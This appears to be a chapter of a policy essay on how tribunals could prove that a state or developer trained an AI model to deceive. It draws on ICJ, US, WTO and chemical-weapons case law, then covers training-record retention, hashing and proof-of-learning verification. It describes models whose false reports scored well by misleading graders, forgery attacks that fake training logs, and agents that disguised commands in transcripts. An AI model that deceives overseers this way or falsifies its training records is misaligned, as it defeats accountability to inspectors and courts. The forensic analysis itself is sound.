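Tribunals infer what a state was trying to do from its records, from how it designed a measure, and from patterns in its conduct, because a state has no single mind to examine. Hundreds of legislators may vote for one law for different reasons, and the officials who apply it may have others.

Suppose a treaty forbids states from building or tolerating deceptive AI systems. A ministry trains a model to answer foreign inspectors' questions about the country's computing centres. The model tells the inspectors that one centre has run no large training jobs all year, but they later obtain the centre's usage log and find two. The officials who graded the model's answers during training never saw such logs. A neighbouring state accuses the government of breaching the treaty. Existing law offers several methods a tribunal could borrow to determine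 the government's purpose.

### When one state controls the evidence

In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 45 officers and sailors died. Britain sued Albania before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's help, or at least that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

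In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the Court found too little evidence for the first two accusations. According to a summary from the International Court of Justice, the presence of mines in Albanian waters did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof. But a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible, so the Court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

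The Court inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, mainly from two facts. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts who visited the coast concluded that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines there. Albania was liable because it knew about the mines and had warned nobody.

This was a finding of knowledge, not purpose, so it bears most directly on the accusation that the government tolerated a deceptive system. The neighbour would look for the ministry's equivalent of the lookout posts, such as a team that compared 200 of the model's answers with the usage logs every week. If one answer in ten was false, the team would have seen about 20 false answers a week. The neighbour would need the monitoring reports, a record of who opened them, and the dates of any changes to the model.

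The same judgment is less useful to a party whose opponent refuses to hand over documents. The Court asked Britain for certain naval orders, Britain refused on grounds of secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

### The redacted defence documents

A similar dispute arose when Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide, which the 1948 Genocide Convention defines as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the Court found in 2007 that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not attribute their acts to Serbia, and held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and failing to cooperate in punishing it.

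Serbia had disclosed documents of its Supreme Defence Council with some passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to order the full versions. The Court refused. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, says in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the judges thought they already had enough evidence. The Court's vice-president, Awn Shawkat Al-Khasawneh, pointed out in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 2007) that Article 49 of the Court's statute let it call for documents. He argued that if Serbia still withheld the passages, the Court should have drawn inferences more freely.

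Outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted passages would have changed the result, but Al-Khasawneh expected them to bear on intent and on Serbia's responsibility for the army's acts, the two questions on which Bosnia most needed evidence. The ministry could create the same difficulty while appearing generous if it released every answer and every score but blacked out, on security grounds, the description of what its graders could see. The neighbour could then prove that false answers scored well, but not that they did so by misleading the graders. A tribunal should therefore judge redactions by the questions they leave open rather than by the number of pages they cover.

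### The only reasonable inference

Without a proven plan to destroy a group, the International Court of Justice will infer intent from a pattern of conduct only under strict conditions. Its 2007 judgment, as quoted in *Separate opinion of Judge Keith*, required a pattern that "could only point to the existence of such intent". In its 2015 judgment on Croatia's suit against Serbia over killings and expulsions in the early 1990s, the court explained that intent must be the only *reasonable* inference, so a far-fetched alternative does not defeat the claim.

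In *Application of Genocide Convention* (2015), Croatia listed 16 factors and argued that any one of them was enough to prove intent to destroy Croats as a group. The International Court of Justice concentrated on the context of the attacks and the attackers' opportunity to destroy the group. It concluded that the attackers had mainly wanted to drive Croats out. Croatia alleged 12,500 deaths in a population of 1.7 to 1.8 million, and the Court considered that number small relative to the population even if it was accurate.

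Examining opportunities to deceive is useful for an AI system too. If the ministry's model usually told inspectors the truth when a lie would have helped the government and nobody could have checked, a purpose to mislead them is less plausible. To test this, the neighbour would need records of all the sessions, including those in which the model was honest.

On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Court for the first time found a state responsible for committing genocide, by nine votes to six. The case concerned Myanmar's "clearance operations" in 2017 against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Court considered that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but it did not fix a total.

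Myanmar offered three other explanations: fighting insurgents, driving the Rohingya out, and punishing them collectively. The Court found no evidence that Myanmar's forces had distinguished civilians from fighters, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026). Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* adds that counter-terrorism does not explain shooting at people who were already fleeing, and that even a policy of expulsion would not account for everything the Court found. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges thought the scale and methods of the violence went beyond collective punishment.

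The Court also held that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. Klamberg (2026) concludes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes the intent in question. The ministry's likely explanations show why the second test matters.

| The ministry's explanation | Record that would test it | Would it exclude a purpose to mislead? |
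|---|---|---|
| The model had outdated information | The data available to the model in each session | Yes, if the data showed no large training job |
| Graders preferred confident answers | Stored answers, scored again by graders who have the usage log | Yes, if the false answers keep their lead |
| Officials wanted to protect military secrets | Grading instructions, and the scores for declining to answer | No, if officials protected the secrets by rewarding false denials |

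The third explanation might not help the government even if it is true. Refusing to answer would also have kept the secret, so if officials gave refusals low scores and false denials high ones, they chose to keep it by misleading the inspectors.

The neighbour would still carry the burden of proof. Myanmar argued that it did not have to prove any innocent inference. An article on the law website Just Security calls this argument mistaken but accepts that Myanmar had no legal burden to prove one. The Court did use its more liberal approach to inference where Myanmar controlled the information or denied investigators access. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) stresses that this did not require Myanmar to disprove genocide. The Court also found that Myanmar had breached a 2020 order to preserve evidence. In a dispute over a model, a tribunal would want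 such an order in place before routine deletion removed the graders and rollouts.

Outside investigators supplied much of the evidence. The Court generally accepted the facts reported by a UN fact-finding mission because the mission used careful methods and corroborated its findings, even though it had applied a lower standard of proof. The Court gave no weight to other bodies' legal conclusions. Similarly, an independent evaluator's measurements of the ministry's model could be strong evidence, but the evaluator's opinion that the model was "deceptive" under the treaty would carry little weight.

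The judgment is final and binds both states. Myanmar must report within two years on how it will restore the Rohingya's position. The Court has not yet set compensation. Myanmar's government has called the ruling unfair.

### "Because of" and "in spite of"

American courts use a lower standard of proof when someone accuses a government of discrimination. Since 1976, the US Supreme Court has held that an unequal effect alone does not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The challenger must show that a discriminatory purpose was, more likely than not, a motivating factor.

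*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) sets out the evidence that can prove it. A developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a suburb of Chicago with 64,000 residents, of whom 27 were Black. The village refused to change the zoning, which allowed only single-family houses on the site. The Court told judges to consider

- the effect of the decision, and whether it falls more heavily on one group,
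- the historical background, especially earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose,
- the specific sequence of events that led to the decision,
- departures from the usual procedure, or from the factors that usually decide such questions, and
- the legislative or administrative history, including minutes, reports and statements made at the time.

In rare cases, the effect of a state's conduct is enough to prove its purpose. The Court cited a 1960 case in which Alabama had redrawn Tuskegee's city boundary from a square into a 28-sided figure. The change removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and no white voters.

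In Arlington Heights, the challengers lost. The zoning dated from 1959, long before the proposal, and the village had followed its usual procedures. The Court observed that the case would have been different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning after learning of the plans. It also explained that even if a challenger proves that discrimination played a part, the government can still win by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

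For the ministry's model, this approach requires the grader's history as well as the scores. Suppose the ministry normally gave graders the usage logs, but withdrew them without the usual review on 4 May, two days after the inspectors announced their visit. The timing and the skipped review would support an inference of purpose. The government might answer that it had withdrawn the logs from every department that week because of a security breach, and access records from the other departments could confirm this. If the developer archived only the final version of the grader, the archive would not show when the ministry withdrew the logs, why it did so, or that it skipped the review.

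*Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) defines the purpose this evidence has to prove. Massachusetts ranked every qualified veteran above every other candidate for most public jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score on one examination but was ranked sixth, behind five male veterans. The legislators knew that the law would hurt women's chances, but the Supreme Court upheld it because purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The challenger has to show that the legislature "selected or reaffirmed" the policy at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

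This resembles Sober's distinction between selection for a property and selection of it. The Massachusetts law selected men, much as the toy selected green balls, but it selected them because they had served in the military. The effects of sex and service could be separated because men who had never served lost out along with Feeney, while women who had served benefited. An investigator does the same with training records when she compares confident false answers with confident true ones, to see whether the falsehood or the confidence raised the score.

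But *Feeney* concerns the reasons of the people who chose the policy, whereas selection for misleading depends on what caused the model's scores. The ministry's officials might choose a grader without usage logs simply because it is cheap, and training might then favour false answers because they fool the grader. Training would have selected for misleading without the officials intending it. The officials might also withhold the logs in the hope of producing a deceptive model and find that it stays honest. They would then have a purpose under *Feeney*, although training had selected nothing deceptive.

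If officials renew a grader every few months, the word "reaffirmed" brings each renewal under the test. A renewal would meet the test if officials made it because the model's denials had satisfied inspectors, even if their first choice of the grader was innocent. It would not meet the test if they knew about the denials and regretted them, but renewed the grader to save money. The neighbour would need records of the reasons for each renewal and of any cheaper or more accurate graders that officials rejected.

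### Design, architecture and structure

World Trade Organization (WTO) law relies less on legislators' reasons. One of its rules prohibits a country from taxing imports more heavily than competing domestic products "so as to afford protection" to its own producers. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), a dispute over lower taxes on the Japanese spirit shochu, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel need not sort through legislators' many reasons for a measure. The panel can usually discern protective application from the "design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the measure. A very large difference in tax may itself be evidence of protective application.

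*Chile – Alcoholic Beverages* (1999) concerned a law that taxed spirits by strength and did not mention where they came from. The rate was 27% for drinks of up to 35% alcohol and rose by 4 percentage points per degree, to 47% for anything above 39%. About three quarters of Chilean production fell into the lowest band and about 95% of the relevant imports into the highest. Chile said it wanted to preserve revenue, remove distinctions between types of spirit, discourage drinking and avoid burdening the poor. The Appellate Body could not see how these aims explained such a steep rise between 35 and 39 degrees, and it found that the law protected Chilean producers.

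It added that the thoughts of individual legislators do not matter, if only because treaty interpreters have no access to them, but that a government's purposes matter to the extent the measure itself expresses them. The complaining state must present enough evidence to raise a presumption that the measure breaks the rule, and the other state must then rebut it. This standard is easier to meet than the ICJ's requirement of fully conclusive evidence of genocide.

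A tribunal applying this method to the ministry's model would examine the design of its reward. It would need the grading instructions, the weight of each component and a record of what the graders could see, but it might not need officials' emails. As in Chile's case, the wording might be neutral. Suppose the instructions award 10 points for a definite answer and 3 for an uncertain one, and do not mention honesty. The tribunal would also need to know how often true and false answers received each score. If 90% of the true answers about sensitive centres had to be uncertain, while the model could always give a definite denial, the neutral rule would favour false denials.

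The method has a serious weakness when applied to training, because a developer often can't predict which habits a reward will produce. In OLMo 3, for example, an apparently neutral way of choosing teachers made the model more sycophantic. Chile's officials, by contrast, could calculate in advance which drinks would fall into each band. An unequal distribution of scores is therefore good evidence of how a reward worked, but weaker evidence that a government wanted it to work that way.

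### Types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by their intended purpose. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and dyes but also to make mustard gas. Banning every such chemical would close factories, and banning only a fixed list would miss new poisons.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons except where a state intends them for purposes the Convention permits, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The exception requires both a permitted purpose and consistent types and quantities, so if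 a state sincerely plans to make ink but holds far more thiodiglycol than its ink industry could use, its stock still counts as a chemical weapon. The Convention also limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the evidence comes mainly from declarations of production and use, which inspectors compare with plant records, stocks and samples. The Convention sets no general standard of proof for breaches. The team that investigated responsibility for chemical attacks in Syria used "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than the International Court of Justice applies to genocide.

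A treaty on AI could use the criterion to restrict deceptive models without banning those used for research. Researchers train models with hidden behaviours, such as those in AuditBench, to test whether auditors can find them. A state could keep such models if their type and number suited that purpose. For example, a small model that runs on an isolated computer and lies about invented facts would fit research into detection. A large model that officials had trained on the habits of named inspectors and connected to the inspectors' own enquiry system would not, even if the project were labelled research.

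The ministry would have to declare the purpose of its training, and the neighbour would compare the declaration with the data, the tasks, the amount of computing used and the places where the model ran. The quantity of data is weaker evidence of purpose than the quantity of a chemical. A factory uses up its thiodiglycol, but anyone can copy a million training examples in minutes, and a few thousand may be enough to teach a model a habit. The amount of training and the extent of deployment are probably better evidence than the size of the dataset.

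### Whether the standard makes breaches impossible to prove

Critics of the ICJ's approach say it makes genocide nearly impossible to prove, since governments that intend genocide rarely put that intent in writing. Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, observes that the debate conflates three questions: how convincing the evidence must be, when a court may infer intent from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or mere knowledge. A state accused over an AI system could benefit from a strict answer to each question. The state also holds the training records, so under a demanding standard it would benefit from keeping them secret.

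The usual reply is that "the graver the offence alleged, the higher the standard of proof", which one judge calls a settled principle in a separate opinion in the Croatian case (International Court of Justice, 2015). Another concern is that making the accusation easier to prove would blur its meaning. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the Court's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and will not necessarily strengthen the Genocide Convention.

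The Myanmar judgment weakens the claim that genocidal intent is impossible to prove. EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) notes that the Court kept its formal standard of fully conclusive evidence, which in practice hardly differs from proof beyond reasonable doubt. The majority combined many factors, including hate speech and the resettlement of Rohingya land. The dissenting judges thought the majority had diluted the threshold by adding up contextual evidence without ruling out other reasonable explanations.

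Several findings are much stronger evidence than one only if they are largely independent. Suppose each of five findings about the ministry is twice as likely if officials wanted to mislead inspectors as if they only wanted a reassuring tone. If the findings are independent, they multiply the odds in favour of the first explanation by 32. If all five result from one careless instruction to the graders, they are little stronger than one finding. A finding that is equally likely on both explanations adds nothing, however bad it looks. A tribunal should ask whether the neighbour's exhibits have a common cause before it counts them.

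A high standard of proof is also less of an obstacle when an investigator can run experiments. Nobody can repeat a military campaign with one order changed, but the neighbour's expert could rescore the ministry's stored answers with the usage logs attached and rule out some innocent explanations. The expert would need access to the graders and the answers. If the government kept its records secret, requiring purpose to be the only reasonable inference could protect it, unless the tribunal was willing to draw inferences from its refusal to disclose them.

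A treaty can be worded to reduce the difficulty of proving purpose without weakening the proof required for the worst accusation. Under the Genocide Convention, a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk. Aceris Law reports that the ICJ required "fully conclusive" evidence for genocide itself but, for breaches of this duty, a high level of certainty appropriate to their seriousness. A treaty on deceptive AI could similarly require proof of purpose to find that a state built such a system, but only proof of ignored warnings to find that it tolerated one.

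## Which training records must be kept, and how they can be checked

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California or New York expressly requires a developer to keep the reward scores, rollouts, preference pairs or checkpoints from a model's training. They mostly require written descriptions, which a developer may have to keep for ten years, and logs of what the finished system did, which it may delete after six months. So before anyone complains, a developer could lawfully discard the records that would help the bank most.

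### Descriptions, operational logs and training records

The command log in the bank's case is an operational log, a record of what a system did in use. The explanation for the false report is in outputs that graders scored months earlier, which the log doesn't include.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it covers | How long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documentation, including a description of training | 10 years after the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
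| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider of a high-risk system | Operational logs under its control | At least six months | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Operational logs under its control | At least six months | Same dates |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation of training, testing and evaluation | No period for the provider; 10 years for a foreign provider's EU representative | 2 August 2025 |
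| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | The same documentation, including old versions | 10 years after the model goes on the market | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Unredacted text of the safety documents they publish | Five years | January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | A published description of the training data | No period | January 2026 |

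The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to these two dates. The earlier date covers systems for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing people's credit, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. Most systems already on sale by the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A model that repairs payments software is probably not high-risk, so the bank would depend on the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*.

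For these models, the European Union requires developers to document the "training and testing process" and evaluation results. Annex XI adds the main design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and where its data came from. The developer in the bank's case could comply by writing that reinforcement learning rewarded repairs that a grading model approved. Even if that sentence were true, a tribunal couldn't use it to work out whether false reports scored higher when the grader lacked the command log. Annex IV goes somewhat further for high-risk systems, covering labelling procedures and requiring signed test reports, but it doesn't mention individual labels or scores either.

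The bank's lawyer would have a weak argument that a reward log is one of the logs required by the European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024). The article covers events "over the lifetime of the system", but the logs have to help identify risks, support monitoring after sale, or track the system's operation. Article 19, which sets the six-month minimum, is also limited to logs that the system itself generates, and a reward log comes from the training software.

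The European Union's *Article 18* therefore requires developers to keep their account of training for ten years, but not the evidence for it. The same is true of the European Commission's general-purpose AI Code of Practice (*Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali*, 2025), except that its signatories must also keep superseded versions of their documentation. This could matter in the bank's case. If the description of the grader changed in July, a month after the analyst's audit, a signatory would have to keep both versions.

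California's duty to keep records is narrow. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the missing text for five years. This provision doesn't require a developer to keep anything if it published the whole document or never wrote the damaging fact down. The act also requires developers to report within 15 days when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Deceiving a third party, such as a bank, doesn't trigger the reporting duty, and the act sets no period for keeping the evidence behind a report.

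AB 2013 is a disclosure law. According to the legislative digest in the State of California's *Artificial intelligence models*, its main requirement is that developers post documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system. A developer can meet this requirement and still delete the data.

New York came closer to a useful rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep their test results until five years after they stopped deploying the model, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It did not cover the scores used to train the model. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law more closely.

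### Ordering a developer to keep more

A regulator can fill part of the gap. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow its AI Office to make an operator retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This wording does not exclude rollouts or checkpoints. Officials may also enter business premises, copy records and seal them. The power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines. If a second company had fine-tuned the bank's model and sold it, a national authority would usually be in charge.

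The order can preserve only records that still exist when the developer receives it. The Office can impose a penalty up to five years after an infringement, or after the infringement ends if it is continuing, but a developer with no earlier duty to keep its rollouts may have deleted them after three months. A developer that ignores the order can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The order also might not help the bank directly, because the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

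A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one has a separate way to get information about it. The European Union now requires the original provider to give the company documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow it technical access for testing. A provider would find it hard to leave an audit like the one in June out of a list of known failure modes. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

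### Preservation once a dispute begins

In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. It usually issues a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting certain material. A hold for a trained model has to reach the engineers who run the training cluster, because a program may automatically delete the stored rollouts, and any contractor who has the preference pairs or the raters' guidelines.

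Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information that it should have preserved. The court asks whether the party failed to take reasonable steps, and whether other evidence can restore or replace what it lost. The available remedies then depend on the harm to the other side and on whether the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

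The rule does not create a duty to keep records before anyone expects a dispute. Suppose the developer deletes each rollout after 90 days. It finishes training in August, sells the model in September, and hears from the bank in December. It deleted the last rollouts in November, probably without breaching any duty. The bank could argue that the June audit should have made the developer expect a complaint, but companies often find faults without expecting lawsuits over them.

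If the developer no longer has the original outputs but still has the checkpoints and the grader, it could generate new outputs for the same tasks and score them. These would be reasonable evidence of how the grader treated false reports. But they would not be the outputs that trained the model, and they might not include the rare honest reports that made the comparison possible.

The copyright cases against OpenAI in New York have tested several of these points. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying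 details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

Those were operational logs, but the dispute over the sample also matters for training records. A developer that searched its reward log for false reports and handed over only the matches would leave out the honest reports on the same tasks. Nobody could then calculate whether false or honest reports scored better.

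The plaintiffs inspected OpenAI's training data on computers the company controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of the plaintiffs' search results on one of them. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could not reliably use it to trace where their articles had gone. In a case about deception, the equivalent would be recovering a set of rollouts without their group numbers or grader versions.

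OpenAI had also deleted two datasets of books in 2022, before the first of these lawsuits. The plaintiffs wanted to know why. OpenAI first said that it had deleted them because they were not in use, and later claimed that its reasons were privileged. In November 2025 Wang ordered the company to produce internal messages about the deletion, and it said that it would appeal. A developer can avoid much of this argument by recording the date of each deletion, the reason and the person who approved it when the deletion happens.

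### Hashes and what they prove

Even a complete archive of training records comes from the developer, whom it might incriminate. The developer has had months to edit the records, so a tribunal needs some way to detect changes.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which for SHA-256 is 32 bytes. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If the developer deposits a file's fingerprint with an outsider on 1 May, anyone who later checks the file against that fingerprint can tell whether it has been altered.

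The developer can cover 5.3 million rollouts, about as many as DeepSeek's early training run produced, by depositing a single fingerprint. It hashes each rollout, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. To prove later that a rollout belongs to the archive, the developer reveals that rollout and 23 fingerprints, which total 736 bytes. Anyone can recompute the root from these without seeing any other rollout. Short records need a random number added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise work out a label with two possible values by hashing both.

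The developer has to place the root outside its own control during training, because a fingerprint first produced after the complaint proves only that nobody has changed the file since then. The archive must also contain the records themselves, which Nautiyal's logs lacked.

A valid hash also doesn't prove that a file is complete. If the developer removes the false reports with the highest rewards before hashing the file, the hash will still match. An investigator can look for gaps in the log's structure. If the settings specify 16 attempts per task, a group of 14 needs an explanation. In the standard version of GRPO, the advantages in a complete group also add up to zero. If the developer removed the false report from the earlier group of four, the other three advantages would add up to −1.71. The developer could recalculate them to hide the gap, but the log would then no longer describe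 the training that produced the model.

A hash of a training log does not prove that the developer used that log to train the model. The developer could keep two logs, train on one and deposit the hash of the other. To rule this out, someone has to show that the model came from the training recorded in the deposited log.

### Replaying parts of the training

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method for checking training records. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the checkpoint saved at the end.

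Checking a sample of the log can be enough to detect falsification. Suppose a log has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 20 of them. A verifier who replays 50 at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one false interval, and one who replays 150 has a 96% chance. The developer must commit to the whole log before learning which intervals the verifier will choose.

A verifier who replays a training step can only check that the result is close to the recorded one. Two runs of the same step on different chips can give slightly different results, because the chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier has to tolerate these small differences, and a forger can use that tolerance. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed how to invent checkpoints and then adjust the training examples very slightly, so that each checkpoint seemed to lead to the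 next. Fang and colleagues described further attacks in 2023, including one that works against a verifier who replays only the largest changes. Thudi and colleagues (2022) found that different batches of examples can produce nearly the same change in a model. This attack is the most relevant to the bank, because a developer might be able to replace incriminating examples with innocent ones and still pass.

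In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which makes such substitution harder. The developer commits to its data, their order and its checkpoints, and starts from random parameters that it can't choose freely. The verifier replays some intervals of training and also tests checkpoints on the examples that the log says were used just before them. A model predicts examples unusually well just after training on them, so the log is suspect if a checkpoint doesn't. The researchers acknowledged that the method can miss a small amount of secretly added data. This is a serious limitation for a case about one habit, because 2,000 rollouts are only 0.04% of 5.3 million.

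More recent work tries to remove the tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) train at higher precision than the model needs, round the results, and record the rounding decisions, so that an auditor with different chips can reproduce each step exactly. Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, handles disputes between two parties who report different results from what should be the same computation. It finds the first operation where they differ, and a referee recalculates only that operation. This would suit a tribunal well, with the developer and the bank's expert as the two parties, but both would need to use software that gives identical results on different chips.

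Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it trained correctly without revealing the data or the model, but they are still far too slow. A 2024 system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,400 steps would take 108 days, and the bank's model is likely to be thousands of times larger than the image model.

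In reinforcement learning, replay also cannot verify what the grader could see, because the training step uses the outputs and their advantages but not that information. The developer could correctly record that a false report scored 0.82, falsely record that the grader had the command log, and still pass the replay. The bank could then no longer prove that the report scored well because it misled the grader.

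The investigator can catch a false entry by running the archived grader again. If the grader gives the report 0.82 without the command log and 0.38 with it, the entry is probably false. She can also check that the stored outputs came from the model. Each output should be reasonably probable under the checkpoint that supposedly produced it, so an honest report that someone added later may be very improbable. These checks need the grader, the checkpoints and the exact text, and losing any one of them makes the other two less useful.

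### A retention schedule for the coding model

The four propositions let us decide which training records are worth keeping. The estimates below are for a hypothetical coding model with 70 billion parameters, trained on as many rollouts as DeepSeek's early run.

| Record | Assumption | Size | Which proposition it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, with prompts, groups and command logs | 5.3 million at 100 kilobytes | 530 GB | False reports scored better, and did so by misleading the grader |
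| Component scores, weights and advantages | 5.3 million at 1 kilobyte | 5 GB | False reports scored better |
| Graders, their instructions and what each could see | Three models at 140 GB | 420 GB | They scored better because they misled the grader |
| Preference pairs and example answers | 1.3 million at 12 kilobytes | 16 GB | The scoring, and not earlier imitation, produced the habit |
| Checkpoints, parameters only | 100 at 140 GB | 14 TB | The scoring produced the habit, and the released model keeps it for that reason |
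| Checkpoints from which training can resume exactly | 20 at 980 GB | 19.6 TB | The scoring produced the habit |

The records total about 35 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage costs about $8,300 a year, or twice that with a second copy. Checkpoints take up 97% of the space. The rollouts, scores and graders, which bear most directly on whether the reports misled anyone, fit in one terabyte.

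For a larger model with 1 trillion parameters, the same checkpoints would need 480 terabytes and cost about $115,000 a year to store. The developer could reasonably save fewer of them, as long as it kept those from before and after each stage of training and each change of grader. It would have less excuse for deleting the scores, because their size does not grow with the model.

The table leaves out the pretraining text. Fifteen trillion fragments at 4 bytes each would take 60 terabytes, more than all the other records combined. No grader scored that text, so it can support an innocent explanation but can't show that training selected for misleading behavior. Keeping an exact list of sources, the filtering code and a hash of the finished collection would be a fair compromise if the developer can still obtain the sources.

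A developer could sensibly keep training records for as long as it offers the model, plus five years, which is how long the AI Office has to act after a continuing infringement ends. The checkpoints from which training can resume are the largest files. The developer could delete them earlier, perhaps two years after release, since an investigator can do a rougher retraining from the parameters alone. Dated notes, audits and deletion records take up almost no space and should be kept for the full period, since they can prove what the developer knew.

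A developer that has to thin the archive should keep a random sample of complete groups, not just the suspicious outputs. It can't predict which habit someone will complain about in three years, and the suspicious outputs are useless without their honest counterparts. If it kept a tenth of the groups, the 1,000 tasks in the earlier comparison would shrink to about 100, still enough to detect a difference as large as 0.41. For a habit that appeared in only 50 tasks, about five would remain, and the comparison would probably fail. The developer should keep all of the earliest groups, because honest reports may have become rare later.

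### Privacy, secrecy and security

Storage is cheap, so the stronger objections to this schedule concern what the archive contains. Preference pairs often come from real conversations, which may contain personal data, and EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep such data. People also have a right to have their data erased, except where the company needs it for legal claims. Keeping data just in case of a future dispute may not qualify for that exception. If a provider processes sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, to correct a bias, EU law requires it to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

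The conflict is smaller for the bank's case than for a case about sycophancy, because rollouts on invented programming tasks contain little personal data and the developer can keep them for years. Conversations with users need more care. The developer could remove names, but an expert would then not see the original training text. It could also seal the originals and delete individual ones on request. If it deletes a conversation together with the random number it added before hashing, the remaining fingerprint reveals almost nothing, and the root of the Merkle tree still matches. A tribunal could then count the deletions. Three missing pairs out of 1,000 would hardly matter, but the developer would need to explain 300 missing pairs that all concerned test reports.

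Trade secrets are a better reason to control access to records than to delete them. Courts already protect trade secrets through protective orders and supervised inspection, as in the OpenAI cases, and the European Union provides for negotiated disclosure when a company wants to see the AI Office's file. The bank's expert may not need the model at first. She could send the developer a program that rescores the selected rollouts and receive only the results. An independent expert would check that the developer ran the program on the archive whose root the developer had deposited.

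Security is the most serious objection to keeping checkpoints. Anyone who steals one has a working copy of the model, possibly from before its safety training. The archive of rollouts is less dangerous but may contain successful attacks and a record of every weakness in the graders. Offline storage reduces both risks, and an investigation that starts months later can tolerate the delay in retrieving files. The developer also has to protect the archive from the models it is training. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had disguised commands in their transcripts, so the training system should write each rollout to storage that no agent can reach or change. It should also deposit the hash before the next training step begins.

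## Who must prove what, and what follows when records are missing

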